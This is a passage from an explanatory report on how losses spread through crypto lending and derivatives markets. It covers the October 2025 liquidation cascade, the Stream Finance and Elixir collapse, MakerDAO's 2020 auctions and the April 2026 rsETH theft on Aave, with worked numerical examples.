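The tariff news would have lowered prices even if nobody had borrowed. To find out how much the liquidation rules added to the fall, Garcia Seuma measured how many dollars of further liquidations each dollar of forced sales triggered on Hyperliquid. This *branching ratio* corresponds to the forced-sale multiplier in August 2007. A cascade can keep growing only if the ratio reaches 1.

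The ratio is the price fall caused by each dollar of selling, multiplied by the value of positions liquidated per unit of price fall. If selling $1 million lowers the price by 0.01%, and that fall triggers another $150,000 of liquidations, the ratio is 0.15.

Garcia Seuma estimated that, throughout the crash, each dollar of forced sales caused about 10 to 20 cents of further forced sales. At that rate, an initial $100 grows to a total of between $111 and $125. One reason the effect was this small is that Hyperliquid's backstop took over 63% of the forced sales without putting them through the order book. On this evidence, the initial fall in prices directly caused most of the liquidations on Hyperliquid, and chain reactions within the exchange added fairly little.

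This is a preprint by one author about one exchange, and its ratio probably understates the effect across the whole market. A forced sale on Binance also lowers prices on Hyperliquid, where it can trigger liquidations that appear to result from an outside shock. The ratio also leaves out the price impact of the first round of liquidations. News triggered that round, but the liquidation rules forced the sales, whereas traders without debt could have waited.

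As in August 2007, the rebound gives another rough measure, because a real loss of value would have lasted. Amberdata recorded these falls:

| Coin | At the lowest point | At the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | 14.9% | 6.8% |
| Ether | 20.1% | 11.6% |
| SOL | 33.0% | 14.9% |
| XRP | 51.3% | 13.5% |
| Dogecoin | 64.7% | 20.5% |
| UNI | 70.1% | 26.9% |

Just over half of Bitcoin's fall and about three-quarters of XRP's had reversed within hours. The part that reversed is too large to blame on the tariffs alone. It includes the effects of forced sales, panic selling and a lack of buyers, but these figures don't show how much each contributed. The rest of the fall may not all be due to the tariffs either, since traders who had lost their margin could not buy again.

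The low branching ratio is compatible with the large temporary falls if a lack of buyers caused much of the drop. With almost no bids left, even a modest sale could sharply lower a small coin's price. Garcia Seuma reaches a similar conclusion from all seven crashes, finding that their severity depended on the initial shock, the positions exposed to it and the withdrawal of buyers, with no sign of a multiplier close to 1. Limits on leverage would reduce the number of positions exposed to a shock, but they would not stop market-makers from withdrawing.

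### How much the winners paid

In December 2025, Tarun Chitra, chief executive of the risk-modelling firm Gauntlet, claimed that Hyperliquid had taken $650 million more than necessary from profitable traders (Protos, *Outdated algorithm caused $650M excess losses on Hyperliquid, report*). He later cut the estimate to between $45.0 million and $51.7 million. His first estimate had counted traders' deposits among their possible losses, although auto-deleveraging takes only their profits. The revised excess is still about half of the roughly $100 million that the losing traders could not pay.

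Chitra and colleagues then replayed the 16 rounds with other rules and found one that reduced the excess to $3 million. Because the replay used the actual prices, it could not show whether leaving more winning positions open would have reduced sales by traders who had lost their hedges, which is the effect that matters most for contagion.

Yan, by contrast, said that auto-deleveraging had left traders better off overall and that Hyperliquid had no bad debt, according to bitbank's *Hyperliquidの創設者、今回の市場変動で不良債権が発生しなかったと発表*. An analysis by Jia and colleagues supports his first claim. They found that Hyperliquid had closed winning shorts near the market's low, so their owners kept profits they would have lost in the rebound.

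Both sides can be right because they use different prices. In the earlier example, a short that the exchange closes at 90 loses 5 compared with the market price of 85. If the price recovers to 95 a few minutes later, the trader is 5 better off than if the position had stayed open. Chitra's estimate uses prices at the time of the closure or shortly afterwards, while Yan and Jia's team use later prices. A basis trader who sells the token at 85 loses money either way.

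In *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging*, Campbell, Hey and colleagues (2026) instead work out which closures leave the exchange safest if prices move again. For a single asset, they find that the exchange should reduce the most leveraged account until its leverage matches the next account's, then reduce both together, and so on. Suppose two shorts each have a position of 100, one with equity of 10 and the other with 20, and the exchange must close 60. It closes 53.3 of the first and 6.7 of the second, which leaves both with a leverage of about 4.7. A queue that took all 60 from the first would leave the second at 5.

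In practice, Hyperliquid tended to close accounts completely, with little regard to their leverage. Campbell and colleagues calculate that this left a higher expected loss than their method would have, but their method is designed to minimise that loss, so the comparison favours it. Partial closures would also let more traders keep part of their hedges.

### A fragile design or a passed test

Wright, an executive at LMAX Group, which runs trading venues, calls the crash a stress test that the market broadly passed in *October’s crash shows crypto has come of age*. The case for this view is that the exchanges kept operating through a record shock and no major institution failed the way FTX did in 2022. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, called accusations that his exchange was to blame "far-fetched", according to Bloomberg's *Binance Founder Zhao Denies Crypto Market Crash Accusations* (2026).

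Haseeb Qureshi of the investment firm Dragonfly said Binance had set up its oracle badly and liquidated positions it should have left alone. SKrypto notes that crypto exchanges have no common rule for pausing trading, unlike US share markets since the Flash Crash. In its *Statement on Recent Market Volatility and Latest Developments in User Protection Measures*, Binance admitted that some parts of its platform failed briefly after 21:18. It paid $283 million in compensation within days, and Bloomberg later reported that it had offered around $600 million in total. These payments are hard to reconcile with the claim that the losses came only from the market.

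The critics have the stronger case on design, but the optimists are right that the exchanges survived. The exchanges stayed solvent partly because their rules passed unpaid losses on to winning traders, so their survival is weak evidence of how well everyone else did. Four months later, no major market-maker or fund had publicly discussed its losses, according to The Defiant's *Who's Responsible for 10/10?*.

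Trading conditions on Hyperliquid suggest that some of the damage lasted. Lim found that by 2 November the gap between buying and selling prices on five major contracts had returned to within 20% of normal. But on four of the five, the amount traders offered at the best prices was still 66% to 79% of its earlier level. A large forced sale would therefore have moved the price further than before, even though a small order cost about the same.

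Binance has since changed how it values the three tokens, and several exchanges have lowered their leverage limits. Relying on one price feed remains a risk elsewhere. On 27 July 2026, a technical error caused the feed for a perpetual on shares in the chipmaker SK Hynix to drop from $1,131.40 to $890.14 in one minute. This 21% fall was enough to wipe out any long with a leverage of 5. Hyperliquid liquidated $59 million of positions within minutes, according to Allium Research's *A 24/7 Equity Perp on Hyperliquid Liquidated $59M in Minutes* (2026).

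## November 2025: Stream Finance and the vaults that lent against its token

The crash of 10 October 2025 may have ruined Stream Finance, a crypto investment fund that had borrowed heavily from automated lending programs. Its lenders learned of the losses only on 4 November, when Stream stopped all withdrawals and announced that an outside manager had lost about $93 million of the fund's assets. Stream's token, xUSD, lost more than three-quarters of its value within a day. Lenders that had accepted xUSD as collateral faced about $285 million of loans that Stream might never repay.

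This is the closest real case to the example of the four lending agents, because one borrower's failure spread to its lenders and then to the lenders' own creditors. People ran Stream and chose which loans the lending programs made, and the programs followed fixed rules, so the case gives little evidence of how AI agents would choose borrowers.

### Who lent to whom

Stream took deposits of USDC, a token designed to be worth one dollar, and gave depositors xUSD in return. Each xUSD was in effect a share in the fund, and its price had reached about $1.26. Omelchenko reports in *How Stream Finance's Collapse Exposed DeFi's Looping Yield Bubble* that Stream advertised a return of 18% a year when Aave, the largest lending pool, paid 4.8%. Depositors could not check how Stream earned this return. The transparency page on its website read "Coming soon!", according to Protos' *Stream Finance halts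 withdrawals after $93M loss, xUSD depegs 75%*.

Elixir issued a similar token, deUSD, also meant to be worth a dollar. According to Chaos Labs' *DeFi’s Contagion Loop*, Elixir started with a fairly simple hedged strategy and moved to increasingly leveraged ones. Chaos Labs sells risk management to lending programs, so it has a commercial interest in showing that others managed risk badly.

Most of the loans went through Morpho, Euler and Silo, programs that host many separate lending markets, each with its own collateral, loan limit and oracle. Depositors usually put their money in a *vault*, a program that spreads it over several markets as a *curator* directs. The curators in this case included the firms TelosC, MEV Capital and Re7 Labs.

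Older lending pools have one set of rules for all depositors, and holders of the pool's own token vote on changes. Zbandut and Goldstein (2025), in *Institutionalizing risk curation in decentralized credit*, cite a finding that Aave changed its key risk settings only 13 times in the first two years of its second version. Curators can react faster and offer depositors a choice of risks. They also compete for deposits, which rewards those that offer high returns. A small number of curators direct a large share of the money.

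People decide which tokens to accept in each market, how much to lend against them, and which oracle to use, and the lending program only enforces those rules. Most of the damage in November 2025 came from these decisions.

### Borrowing repeatedly against the same money

Suppose an agent has 100 of a token and can borrow up to 80% of its collateral's value. It pledges the token, borrows 80 and buys 80 more of the token. It pledges those too, borrows 64, and continues. Each loan is 80% of the one before:

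| Loans taken | Collateral | Debt | Equity | Price fall that removes all equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100% |
| 1 | 180 | 80 | 100 | 56% |
| 2 | 244 | 144 | 100 | 41% |
| 5 | 369 | 269 | 100 | 27% |
| 10 | 457 | 357 | 100 | 22% |
| No limit on loans | 500 | 400 | 100 | 20% |

The total collateral approaches the agent's own money divided by one minus the loan limit, here 100 / 0.2 = 500. At a loan limit of 90%, it would approach 1,000, and a 10% fall in the collateral's value would wipe out the agent's equity.

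The agent profits from the difference between what the token earns and what the loans cost. If the token earns 18% a year and the loans cost 10%, the fully borrowed agent earns 90 a year, pays 40 and keeps 50, a profit equal to half its own money. If the cost of the loans rises to 25%, it loses 10 a year. A rise in interest rates can therefore make the agent fail even if the token's price doesn't change.

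Stream borrowed USDC against its own token, xUSD, and could use the USDC to create more xUSD and pledge that as well. Collateral normally protects a lender if the borrower fails, but the value of xUSD depended on Stream itself. Bankless repeated reports that a single Stream wallet held 60% of all xUSD and had borrowed about 90% of its value through Euler.

Stream's true leverage is uncertain. A week before the collapse, the pseudonymous trader CBB warned that Stream had $170 million of assets and $530 million of borrowing, which many reports described as leverage of 4.1. But 530 divided by 170 is 3.1. Leverage would be 4.1 only if the $170 million was Stream's own money and the $530 million was borrowed on top of it.

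Stream's own figures were $160 million of user deposits and $520 million of total positions, according to *The Loop Contagion*, an anonymous article published by Rekt. This implies leverage of about 3.3 and debt of $360 million. The founders' later lawsuit put the $93 million loss at about 17.5% of assets under management, which also implies a total of roughly $530 million. CBB's larger number was therefore probably Stream's total positions, including what it had bought with borrowed money.

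Stream's lenders were in danger because some of its assets were claims on firms whose own assets were claims on Stream. On Stream's figures alone, the lenders should have been safe, because a loss of $93 million would have left assets of $427 million against debts of $360 million. Depositors would have lost 58% of their money.

### How Stream and Elixir held claims on each other

On 28 October, a lead developer at the investment platform Yearn, known as Schlag, described a private Morpho market in which Elixir supplied the USDC and Stream was the only borrower, with xUSD as collateral. Stream also used USDC to create deUSD, borrowed against the deUSD and used the loan to create more xUSD. Schlag calculated that $1.9 million of USDC had produced about 14.5 million xUSD. Repeated borrowing alone would multiply the money that much only if each loan could be about 87% of the collateral's value.

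In a simplified version of the balance sheets, Elixir starts with 100 in cash, and outside investors hold 100 deUSD. Elixir lends the cash to Stream, which uses it to buy 100 new deUSD from Elixir. Elixir then has the cash again and can repeat the loan.

| Times repeated | Elixir's cash | Elixir's loans to Stream | deUSD held by outsiders | deUSD held by Stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
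| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 100 | 300 |

After three rounds, Elixir appears to have assets of 400, although nobody has put in new money. If the two firms cancel their debts to each other, Elixir's cash of 100 covers the outsiders in full. If Stream stops repaying its loans but can still exchange its deUSD for cash, Elixir's 100 in cash has to cover 400 of claims, so everyone gets 25 cents on the dollar.

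The real amounts were similar on the two sides. Chaos Labs put Elixir's exposure to Stream at $68 million, about 65% of the assets behind deUSD. Those assets totaled about $105 million, of which $37 million was independent of Stream. On 6 November, Elixir said Stream held about 90% of the remaining deUSD, worth roughly $75 million, according to Tiger Research's *Collapse of the Defi Jenga*.

Elixir paid other deUSD holders and excluded Stream. Threshold Network (2025) records that by 6 November Elixir had processed 80% of the redemptions by holders other than Stream, at one USDC per deUSD. It then closed deUSD down and opened a claims process for the remaining holders. Elixir could plausibly have covered all the outsiders' redemptions. If $105 million of deUSD existed at first and Stream held $75 million of it, outsiders held about $30 million, less than the $37 million of independent backing.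 This estimate is rough because the figures come from different days.

Cancelling the two debts does not help a third party that lent to Stream and took deUSD as collateral. Some Morpho vaults had made such loans, and deUSD's market price fell more than 97% in a day. Elixir chose to include these lenders in its claims process, so their recovery depended on people at Elixir accepting their claims.

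### From a hidden loss to frozen withdrawals

Apart from interest calculations and the oracle, people made almost every decision in the sequence:

| Date in 2025 | What happened | Person or program |
|---|---|---|
| 10 October | A trader for Stream allegedly lost money on a private loan and used Stream's assets to cover it | Person |
| 28 October | Schlag and CBB published warnings; some curators reduced their lending | People |
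| 3 November | A theft of $128 million from Balancer, an automated exchange, alarmed investors, who rushed to withdraw from Stream | People |
| 4 November | Stream disclosed the loss and froze deposits and withdrawals | People |
| From 4 November | Some markets reached 100% utilisation, and their interest rates rose to about 88% a year | Programs |
| From 4 November | Oracles kept xUSD near $1.26, so no liquidations started | Programs, with settings chosen by people |
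| 6 November | Elixir announced the end of deUSD | People |
| 12–13 November | MEV Capital removed two failed markets from its vaults and recorded the losses | People |

Reported falls in xUSD range from 73% to more than 85%. Some reports start from $1, the price they assume xUSD was meant to hold, although it had been trading near $1.26. The first-day price of $0.27 was 79% below $1.26, and the low of $0.16 that Omelchenko recorded was 87% below it.

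The cause of the $93 million loss is known only from allegations. Stream's founders had handed the business to a trader, Caleb McMeans, in January 2025, and they sued him in federal court in California on 8 December. DL News' *Stream Finance founders sue business partner* reports their claim that he let another trader invest more than $90 million outside the blockchain, where nobody else could follow it. They believe that this second trader could not meet a margin call on a personal loan on 10 October, lost the position and took Stream's assets to cover the debt. They say he admitted on 2 November that he had lost nearly everything.

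The complaint acknowledges that the precise facts of the loss "remain unclear". McMeans had written earlier that none of the strategies he ran himself had lost money, and that he learned of the loss only shortly before Stream announced it. If the founders are right, a forced sale on one market led to an unpaid debt on another, and a person with access to both accounts linked the two. Neither a lending program nor a curator could have found that link in blockchain data.

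People had much more time to react than in the crashes of 2010 and 2012. The alleged loss came 25 days before the announcement, and the public warnings about a week before. Hyperithm, a firm that managed vaults, said on 28 October that it had removed its exposure to xUSD, but it still had $2.6 million stuck in an xUSD market after the collapse. Re7 Labs also began lowering its limits when it noticed that borrowers using deUSD seemed to be connected to Stream. Other curators had the same warnings but kept lending, perhaps because leaving meant giving up the returns that attracted their depositors.

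### Exposure and realised loss

The $285 million figure comes from Yields and More, a group of analysts who, within hours of the announcement, added up the loans and vaults connected to Stream. Trevee, one of the affected firms, later estimated $283 million, according to DL News' *How the Stream Finance debacle affected the rest of DeFi*. TelosC had the largest share, $123.6 million, followed by Elixir with $68 million, MEV Capital with $25.4 million, Varlamore with $19.2 million and Re7 Labs with $14.3 million.

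These are exposures, the amounts that lenders could have lost if they recovered nothing. The later accounts are less complete, but they show how much the outcomes varied:

| Lender | Reported exposure | What followed in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| MEV Capital | $25.4 million | Loss of 3.6% in its USDC vault on Ethereum, and about $600,000 in its vault on Arbitrum |
| Re7 Labs | $14.3 million | Stream repaid part of its loans; Re7 moved its remaining funds out of the xUSD markets |
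| Trevee | $14.7 million | Full recovery announced for holders of one of its tokens |
| Elixir | $68 million | Redemptions at one dollar for most holders other than Stream |

MEV Capital's figures come from Threshold Network. The 3.6% loss arose from loans against Elixir's token, so those depositors lost money even though their vault had not lent against xUSD. Re7's account, in MEXC's *Re7 Labs merilis laporan tentang dampak de-pegging xUSD*, also mentions a separate amount of about $13 million at risk from Stable Labs, the issuer of another dollar token. Chaos Labs thought the token's collapse had exposed a shortfall in Stable Labs' reserves that dated back to 10 October. If so, the same shock hit both issuers, even if Stream's failure prompted the withdrawals that revealed the shortfall.

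Adding exposures along a chain also counts the same loss more than once, as with the unpaid debts in the clearing model. Squiffs, in *Contagion Fears Loom as Stream Finance Discloses $93 Million Loss*, quotes a depositor who had put family savings into what he thought was a safe USDC vault on the investment platform Beefy. Beefy had passed the money to Silo, where a vault run by Varlamore lent it against xUSD. If xUSD becomes worthless, each firm in this chain can report the same loss of 100 as its own exposure of 100.

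Yei Finance also had losses that were not in the original count. It had accepted a token that depended on deUSD, and when that token fell to zero, Yei had $8.6 million of bad debt, which its team promised to cover. The chain from Stream to Elixir to Yei is clear evidence of contagion, because Yei could suffer this loss without having lent anything to Stream.

Withdrawals were much larger than any of these losses. By Rekt's account, deposits in curators' vaults fell by $2.8 billion, from $10.3 billion to $7.5 billion. That drop was about ten times Stream's debt, but fear did not cause all of it. When a borrower unwinds a $500 position that it built from $100 of its own money, total deposits can fall by $400 without anyone losing anything.

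The collapse also renewed a dispute over how to organise lending. Stani Kulechov, Aave's founder, said that curators take excessive risks to make their vaults stand out. Paul Frambot of Morpho replied that vaults are like investment funds, some of which do badly. Separate markets contained the damage at MEV Capital's Ethereum vault, where 96.4% of the money was unaffected, but did not protect the depositor on Beefy, whose whole deposit had gone into loans against xUSD.

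Creditors have made slow progress since. Elixir claimed a right to full repayment at $1, ahead of everyone else, but Coinspeaker reported that Stream refused to pay until lawyers had settled the order in which creditors would be paid. In May 2026, Stream's representatives announced a plan to sell the remaining assets through a new Delaware company. Inabinet, in *Bankrupt Yield Fund 'Stream Finance' Commences Liquidation Process*, reports that one specialist thought they would probably avoid formal bankruptcy, and that avoiding it would be faster and cheaper but would leave Stream's conduct before the collapse less closely examined. The representatives later asked creditors to submit claims through an online form, according to The Defiant's *Stream Finance Starts Collecting Creditor Claims in Step Toward 'Global Resolution'*.

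None of this coverage reports a court ruling on who caused the loss or who gets paid first. An anonymous Rekt estimate from the weeks after the collapse put the remaining assets at $79 million. That would pay lenders about 28 cents on the dollar if they rank ahead of Stream's depositors, or about 18 cents if they rank equally with the $160 million of frozen deposits.

### A price that stayed at $1.26

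Suppose a vault lends 100 USDC against 100 xUSD. The oracle values each xUSD at $1.26, so the debt is 79% of the collateral. If the liquidation threshold is 90%, liquidation should start when xUSD falls to about $1.11. When the market price reaches $0.27, the collateral is worth $27 and the vault has $73 of bad debt. But the lending program doesn't liquidate the loan, because the oracle still supplies a price of $1.26 and the calculated ratio stays at 79%.

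According to CoinShares' *The xUSD collapse*, borrowers had pledged about $107 million of xUSD at a fixed price of $1.27 in Euler's markets on Plasma, one of several blockchains where Euler operates. Accounts differ on how the price was fixed. CoinShares says it was written into the code, Tiger Research says somebody updated it by hand, and Rekt says an oracle read it from a contract. Different markets may have used different methods, but all of them kept the price fixed.

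Rising interest rates did not help either. Lending programs raise the rate steeply when utilisation is high, to encourage borrowers to repay and depositors to stay. An insolvent borrower cannot repay, so the interest only adds to its unpaid debt. In the example, a rate of 88% a year would take roughly two months to lift the debt from 79% to 90% of the collateral's fixed value. The program would start a liquidation only at that point, although the collateral would have been nearly worthless since the first day.

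The fixed price worsened some losses but probably not most, although CoinShares thought it made the collapse far worse. A liquidation recovers money only if someone buys the collateral, and few people wanted xUSD once Stream had stopped exchanging it for USDC. With an accurate oracle, the programs would have tried to sell $107 million of xUSD on Plasma alone. The first lenders to sell might have recovered something, but their sales would have lowered the price for the others. The sales would not have changed the shortfall in Stream's assets.

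The fixed price also let informed depositors leave at the expense of the rest. Suppose a vault has 1,000 in deposits, and 73 of the loan it made is bad debt, so the deposits are really worth 92.7 cents on the dollar. The vault still counts the loan in full and pays 100 cents to anyone who leaves. If half the depositors withdraw, the others have 427 left to cover claims of 500, and their loss doubles from 7.3% to 14.6%.

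An oracle price that is too high can also let traders borrow more than their collateral is worth. At Compound, another large lending pool, the oracle valued deUSD at $1.06 while it traded between $0.86 and $1. If the loan limit were 90%, a trader could buy deUSD at $0.86, borrow $0.954 against it and never repay, making more than nine cents per token. Tiger Research reports that traders did exploit the gap. People at Gauntlet, Compound's risk manager, stopped withdrawals in the main markets about 40 hours before deUSD fell to zero. The halt also locked in depositors who had nothing to do with Elixir.

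### The case for a fixed price

Curators had a reasonable argument for fixed prices. A token that its issuer will exchange for $1.26 can trade briefly at $1.10 because one large holder needs cash that day. If the oracle follows the market, the program liquidates sound loans, the forced sales push the price down further, and borrowers lose money over a dip that would have ended on its own. With a fixed price, the program liquidates no loans during the dip, and traders come in to buy at $1.10 and redeem at $1.26.

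Relying on market prices had hurt borrowers twice that year. In May 2025, an oracle briefly reported deUSD at $1.03 on one blockchain, and Euler's program liquidated more than $500,000 of positions held by people who had borrowed deUSD. In October, Binance did similar harm by using its own market price for USDe. A fixed price would have protected borrowers in both cases.

The argument for a fixed price depends on the issuer's ability to redeem. While redemption works, the fixed price can be more accurate than the market price. Once redemption stops, the fixed price rests only on the issuer's earlier promise. The argument was weak for Stream even before 4 November, because outsiders could not check its assets and much of its token served as collateral for its own loans. After that date, no ordinary holder could exchange xUSD at $1.26.

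A lending program could automatically check whether redemptions are going through, keep the fixed price while they are, and block new loans as soon as they stop. Another compromise would be to average market prices over several hours, which would limit the effect of a faulty quote while still registering a collapse fairly quickly. Having a curator change the price by hand is less safe, because many vaults impose a waiting period on changes so that depositors can object or leave. Zbandut and Goldstein (2026), in *Vault as a credit instrument*, point out that this delay prevents operators from intervening during a crisis.

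### MakerDAO in March 2020

Liquidation can also fail even when it starts on time. MakerDAO, an early lending program, issued a dollar token called DAI to borrowers who pledged ether, typically worth at least one and a half times the loan. When the ether's value fell below the required level, the program auctioned the ether, and outside programs called *keepers* bid for it in DAI.

On 12 March 2020, as markets fell around the world at the start of the pandemic, ether lost more than 40% of its value. So many people tried to trade at once that the fee for processing a transaction on Ethereum rose sharply. Many keepers offered fees that were now too low, or ran out of DAI, so their bids did not arrive before the auctions ended. A few bidders noticed that they had no competition, bid zero DAI, and won ether worth about $8 million.

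Suppose a loan of 100 is backed by ether worth 145. In a normal auction, the keeper pays 100, which covers the debt, in exchange for part of the ether, and the borrower gets back most of the remaining 45. If the winning bid is zero, the borrower loses all 45 and the program has a bad debt of 100. MakerDAO's total shortfall was a little over $5 million, and borrowers lost most of the rest of the $8 million.

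The program had followed its rules. Its designers had assumed that several keepers would always be able to bid, and nobody had set a minimum price. People then decided how to repair it. Holders of MakerDAO's governance token voted for longer auctions, and the system sold new governance tokens to cover the shortfall. Zbandut and Goldstein's 2026 paper treats congestion as a separate source of loss for depositors, because liquidations cost more in the crises that require them.

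Ether still sold for more than $100 elsewhere that day, so MakerDAO's collateral kept its value, and a longer auction or a minimum price would have saved most of the money. Neither would have helped Stream's lenders much, because their collateral was a claim on the borrower that had just failed. They needed a lower loan limit or a ban on xUSD as collateral. Only their curators could have imposed either, and only before making the loans.

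## April 2026: a bad loan on Aave and the withdrawals that followed

On 18 April 2026, a thief stole 116,500 rsETH, a token issued by the crypto firm KelpDAO, from the firm's bridge between blockchains. The theft left copies of the token on other blockchains without full backing. The thief pledged most of the stolen tokens as collateral on Aave, the largest lending pool, borrowed about $190 million of ether and had no reason to repay it. Depositors who had never owned rsETH then rushed to withdraw their money.

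Aave's deposits fell by about $10.1 billion within three days, from $45.8 billion to $35.7 billion, according to OAK Research's *KelpDAO Hack* (2026). The drop was more than 40 times the highest estimate of the bad debt, although part of it probably came from falling prices of the deposited tokens. Aave's programs followed fixed rules throughout, and people made the emergency decisions. The number of withdrawals made by automated depositors is unknown.

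### A loan that worked like a sale

Each rsETH represents ether that KelpDAO has locked up to earn income. The thief put 89,567 rsETH into Aave, which valued them at $221 million, and borrowed $193 million, almost all of it in WETH, the form of ether that lending programs use. Aave's *rsETH Incident Report (April 20, 2026)*, written by the firms that manage the pool's risks, lists the positions.

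OAK Research points out that selling that many tokens would have crashed their price. By borrowing against them instead, the thief got about 87 cents for each dollar of rsETH without lowering the price. Borrowers normally repay to get their collateral back, but the thief had little reason to spend $193 million to recover stolen tokens that few people would buy.

Aave let some borrowers take loans of up to 93% of the value of their rsETH, and liquidated only when the debt reached 95%, according to Greenfield, in *[TEMP CHECK] Post-rsETH Collateral Framework*. Limits this high can make sense when a borrower pledges one kind of ether to borrow another, since the two prices usually move together, but they leave little room for a failure of the token itself. BGD Labs, which worked on Aave's software, had warned in February 2025 about the security of rsETH's bridge, but Aave accepted the token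 anyway.

Aave tracks each loan by its *health factor*:

health factor = collateral × liquidation threshold / debt

Anyone may liquidate a loan whose health factor is below 1. The thief's largest position had collateral of $131.1 million and a debt of $121.3 million, so its health factor was 131.1 × 0.95 / 121.3, or about 1.03. After the theft, the oracle still supplied the old exchange rate for rsETH, much as the oracles for Stream's token had done, so the health factor stayed above 1 and the loan could not be liquidated.

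### Why the estimates of bad debt differed

KelpDAO's bridge held a reserve of rsETH on Ethereum to back the copies on other blockchains, such as Arbitrum, Base and Mantle. After the theft, the reserve contained 40,373 rsETH against 152,577 copies, so 112,204 copies were unbacked. The size of Aave's bad debt depended on how KelpDAO would divide this shortfall.

If all holders shared it, every rsETH would lose 112,204 / (629,689 + 112,204), or 15.1% of its value. If only the copies bore it, each would be worth 40,373 / 152,577 of its old value, a loss of 73.5%, and rsETH on Ethereum would lose nothing. Aave's risk managers calculated the bad debt in both cases:

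| | All holders share the shortfall | Only the copies bear it |
|---|---|---|
| Total bad debt | $123.7 million | $230.1 million |
| Share of WETH deposits lost on Ethereum | 1.5% | 0% |
| On Base | 3.0% | 23.3% |
| On Arbitrum | 3.1% | 26.7% |
| On Mantle | 9.5% | 71.5% |

The same shortfall creates more bad debt when it falls on fewer loans, because each loan has some extra collateral that can absorb losses. Suppose two borrowers each owe 93 against rsETH worth 100, and the tokens lose 20 in total. If each borrower's collateral loses 10, both loans are 3 short and the bad debt is 6. If one borrower's collateral loses all 20, the bad debt is 13, because the other borrower's extra 7 absorbs none of the loss.

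Most of the possible bad debt came from borrowers who had nothing to do with the theft. They had pledged rsETH and borrowed close to the limit, so a bridge failure made their loans unsafe too. At the reduced values, and ignoring liquidation costs, the thief's own loans would have been about $15 million short in the first case and about $47 million short in the second.

Aave's users argued about which outcome was fair. Some said that buyers of the copies had accepted the bridge's risks in return for lower fees. Others replied that KelpDAO's own documents gave every rsETH the same claim on the same assets. In either case, people who had lent WETH would bear the bad debt. One large depositor on Arbitrum wrote that he had never used rsETH and had no idea how it was created.

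### The reward for leaving first

Suppose a pool has deposits of 100, of which it has lent 80 and kept 20 in cash. Borrowers will never repay 10 of the 80. If nobody withdraws and the pool spreads the loss evenly, each depositor loses 10%.

Until someone records the loss, though, the pool pays anyone who leaves in full. If depositors with 20 withdraw, the other 80 of deposits bears the whole loss of 10, which is 12.5%. The pool has now lent out everything it has left, so utilisation is 100%. Further withdrawals have to wait for sound borrowers to repay, and each repayment lets somebody else leave:

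| Withdrawn in full | Source of the cash | Deposits left | Loss for those who stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 100 | 10% |
| 20 | Idle cash | 80 | 12.5% |
| 50 | Idle cash and 30 of repayments | 50 | 20% |
| 80 | Idle cash and 60 of repayments | 20 | 50% |
| 90 | Idle cash and 70 of repayments | 10 | 100% |

Zbandut and Goldstein trace the theory of runs to a 1983 paper by Diamond and Dybvig. In that model, a bank lends for longer than its depositors have promised to wait, so a run and a calm outcome are both possible. Each depositor does best by doing what the others do, whether that is staying or leaving. Deposit insurance, or a central bank that will lend to the bank, can rule out the run.

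The example above is harsher than this, because a depositor who stays loses 10% even if nobody else moves, so leaving is better whatever the others do. The pool could remove that advantage by recording the loss at once and paying everyone 90 cents on the dollar. Aave's managers could not easily do so in April, because KelpDAO had not said who would bear the shortfall, and the loss for a depositor on Mantle could have been anywhere from 9.5% to 71.5%.

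On Ethereum, even if depositors had withdrawn half of the WETH without taking a loss, those who remained would have lost only about 3%. Many of those who withdrew there were probably more afraid of being unable to get their money for weeks than of losing some of it.

Speed also mattered once the idle cash was gone. A user on Aave's forum warned that bot owners could watch for each repayment and withdraw it immediately, while ordinary depositors could not. The same user opposed reopening the WETH markets before the losses were settled, because every withdrawal increased the remaining depositors' share of them.

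Aave's insurers also tried to withdraw their tokens. They had staked them in a scheme called Umbrella, which pays stakers a fee but destroys some of their tokens if the pool has bad debt. Umbrella held 23,507 WETH, worth about $54 million, to cover losses on the Ethereum blockchain only. By 20 April, the owners of 80% of that WETH had started the 20-day notice period for withdrawing it.

The risk managers recommended pausing Umbrella immediately, until the situation was resolved. They said that if the pause lasted more than 22 days, all the existing notices would expire before anyone could act on them. Several users objected that a pause would change the terms retroactively. Insurance gives depositors little protection if insurers can withdraw it during an emergency, but fewer people will offer it if managers can stop them from withdrawing whenever a claim looks likely.

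### How Aave sets interest rates

Aave's program sets the cost of borrowing from utilisation alone, with no judgement about who is borrowing. The rate rises slowly up to a target utilisation and steeply above it. Leaving out any minimum rate, the rule is:

up to the target: rate = s₁ × U / T

above the target: rate = s₁ + s₂ × (U − T) / (1 − T)

U is utilisation, T is the target, and s₁ and s₂ set how far the rate climbs in each stage. On Ethereum, Aave's managers later set s₁ to 2%, s₂ to 3% and T to 94%. With those settings, a borrower pays 1% a year at a utilisation of 47%, 2% at 94%, 3.5% at 97% and 5% at 100%.

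By 20 April the WETH pools on Ethereum, Arbitrum, Base, Linea and Mantle had all reached 100% utilisation, with less than $20 of WETH left unlent in each. Under the interest-rate rule, borrowers on the four smaller networks then paid between 8.5% and 10.5% a year. The managers' later changes imply that borrowers there had paid no more than about 1.5% while utilisation was below the target.

Such a jump hurts anyone who borrows ether to buy more locked-up ether. Suppose a borrower owes 900 ether and holds 1,000 ether's worth of a token that earns 3% a year, or 30 ether. At a borrowing rate of 3%, the interest is 27 ether and the borrower makes 3 a year, but at 10.5% the interest is 94.5 and the borrower loses 64.5, almost two-thirds of the 100 ether of equity.

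The risk managers responded by cutting the rate at full utilisation to 3% on the four smaller networks on 19 April and to 5% on Ethereum the next morning. One forum user had asked for a steeper rise instead. High rates would have put more pressure on sound borrowers to repay, which was the only way for depositors to get cash. But many of those borrowers would have had to sell their locked-up ether tokens to repay, and forced sales on that scale could have created new bad debt. The rate did not affect the thief's behaviour, but interest added to the debt that nobody would pay.

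### Effects beyond rsETH

The largest group affected was the 6,077 WETH depositors across the five networks, who had to wait to withdraw their funds while utilisation stayed at 100%.

The shortage also threatened people who had lent dollar tokens to borrowers with WETH as collateral. When such a loan fails, a liquidator pays off the debt and normally receives WETH, which is easy to sell. With the pool empty, the liquidator would receive only a claim on the pool and would have to wait to withdraw the WETH. Aave's managers estimated that a 20% fall in ether's price would make $53 million of loans on Ethereum eligible for liquidation, and that a 50% fall would make $940 million eligible. After a 50% fall, about $101 million of bad debt would remain even after liquidations.

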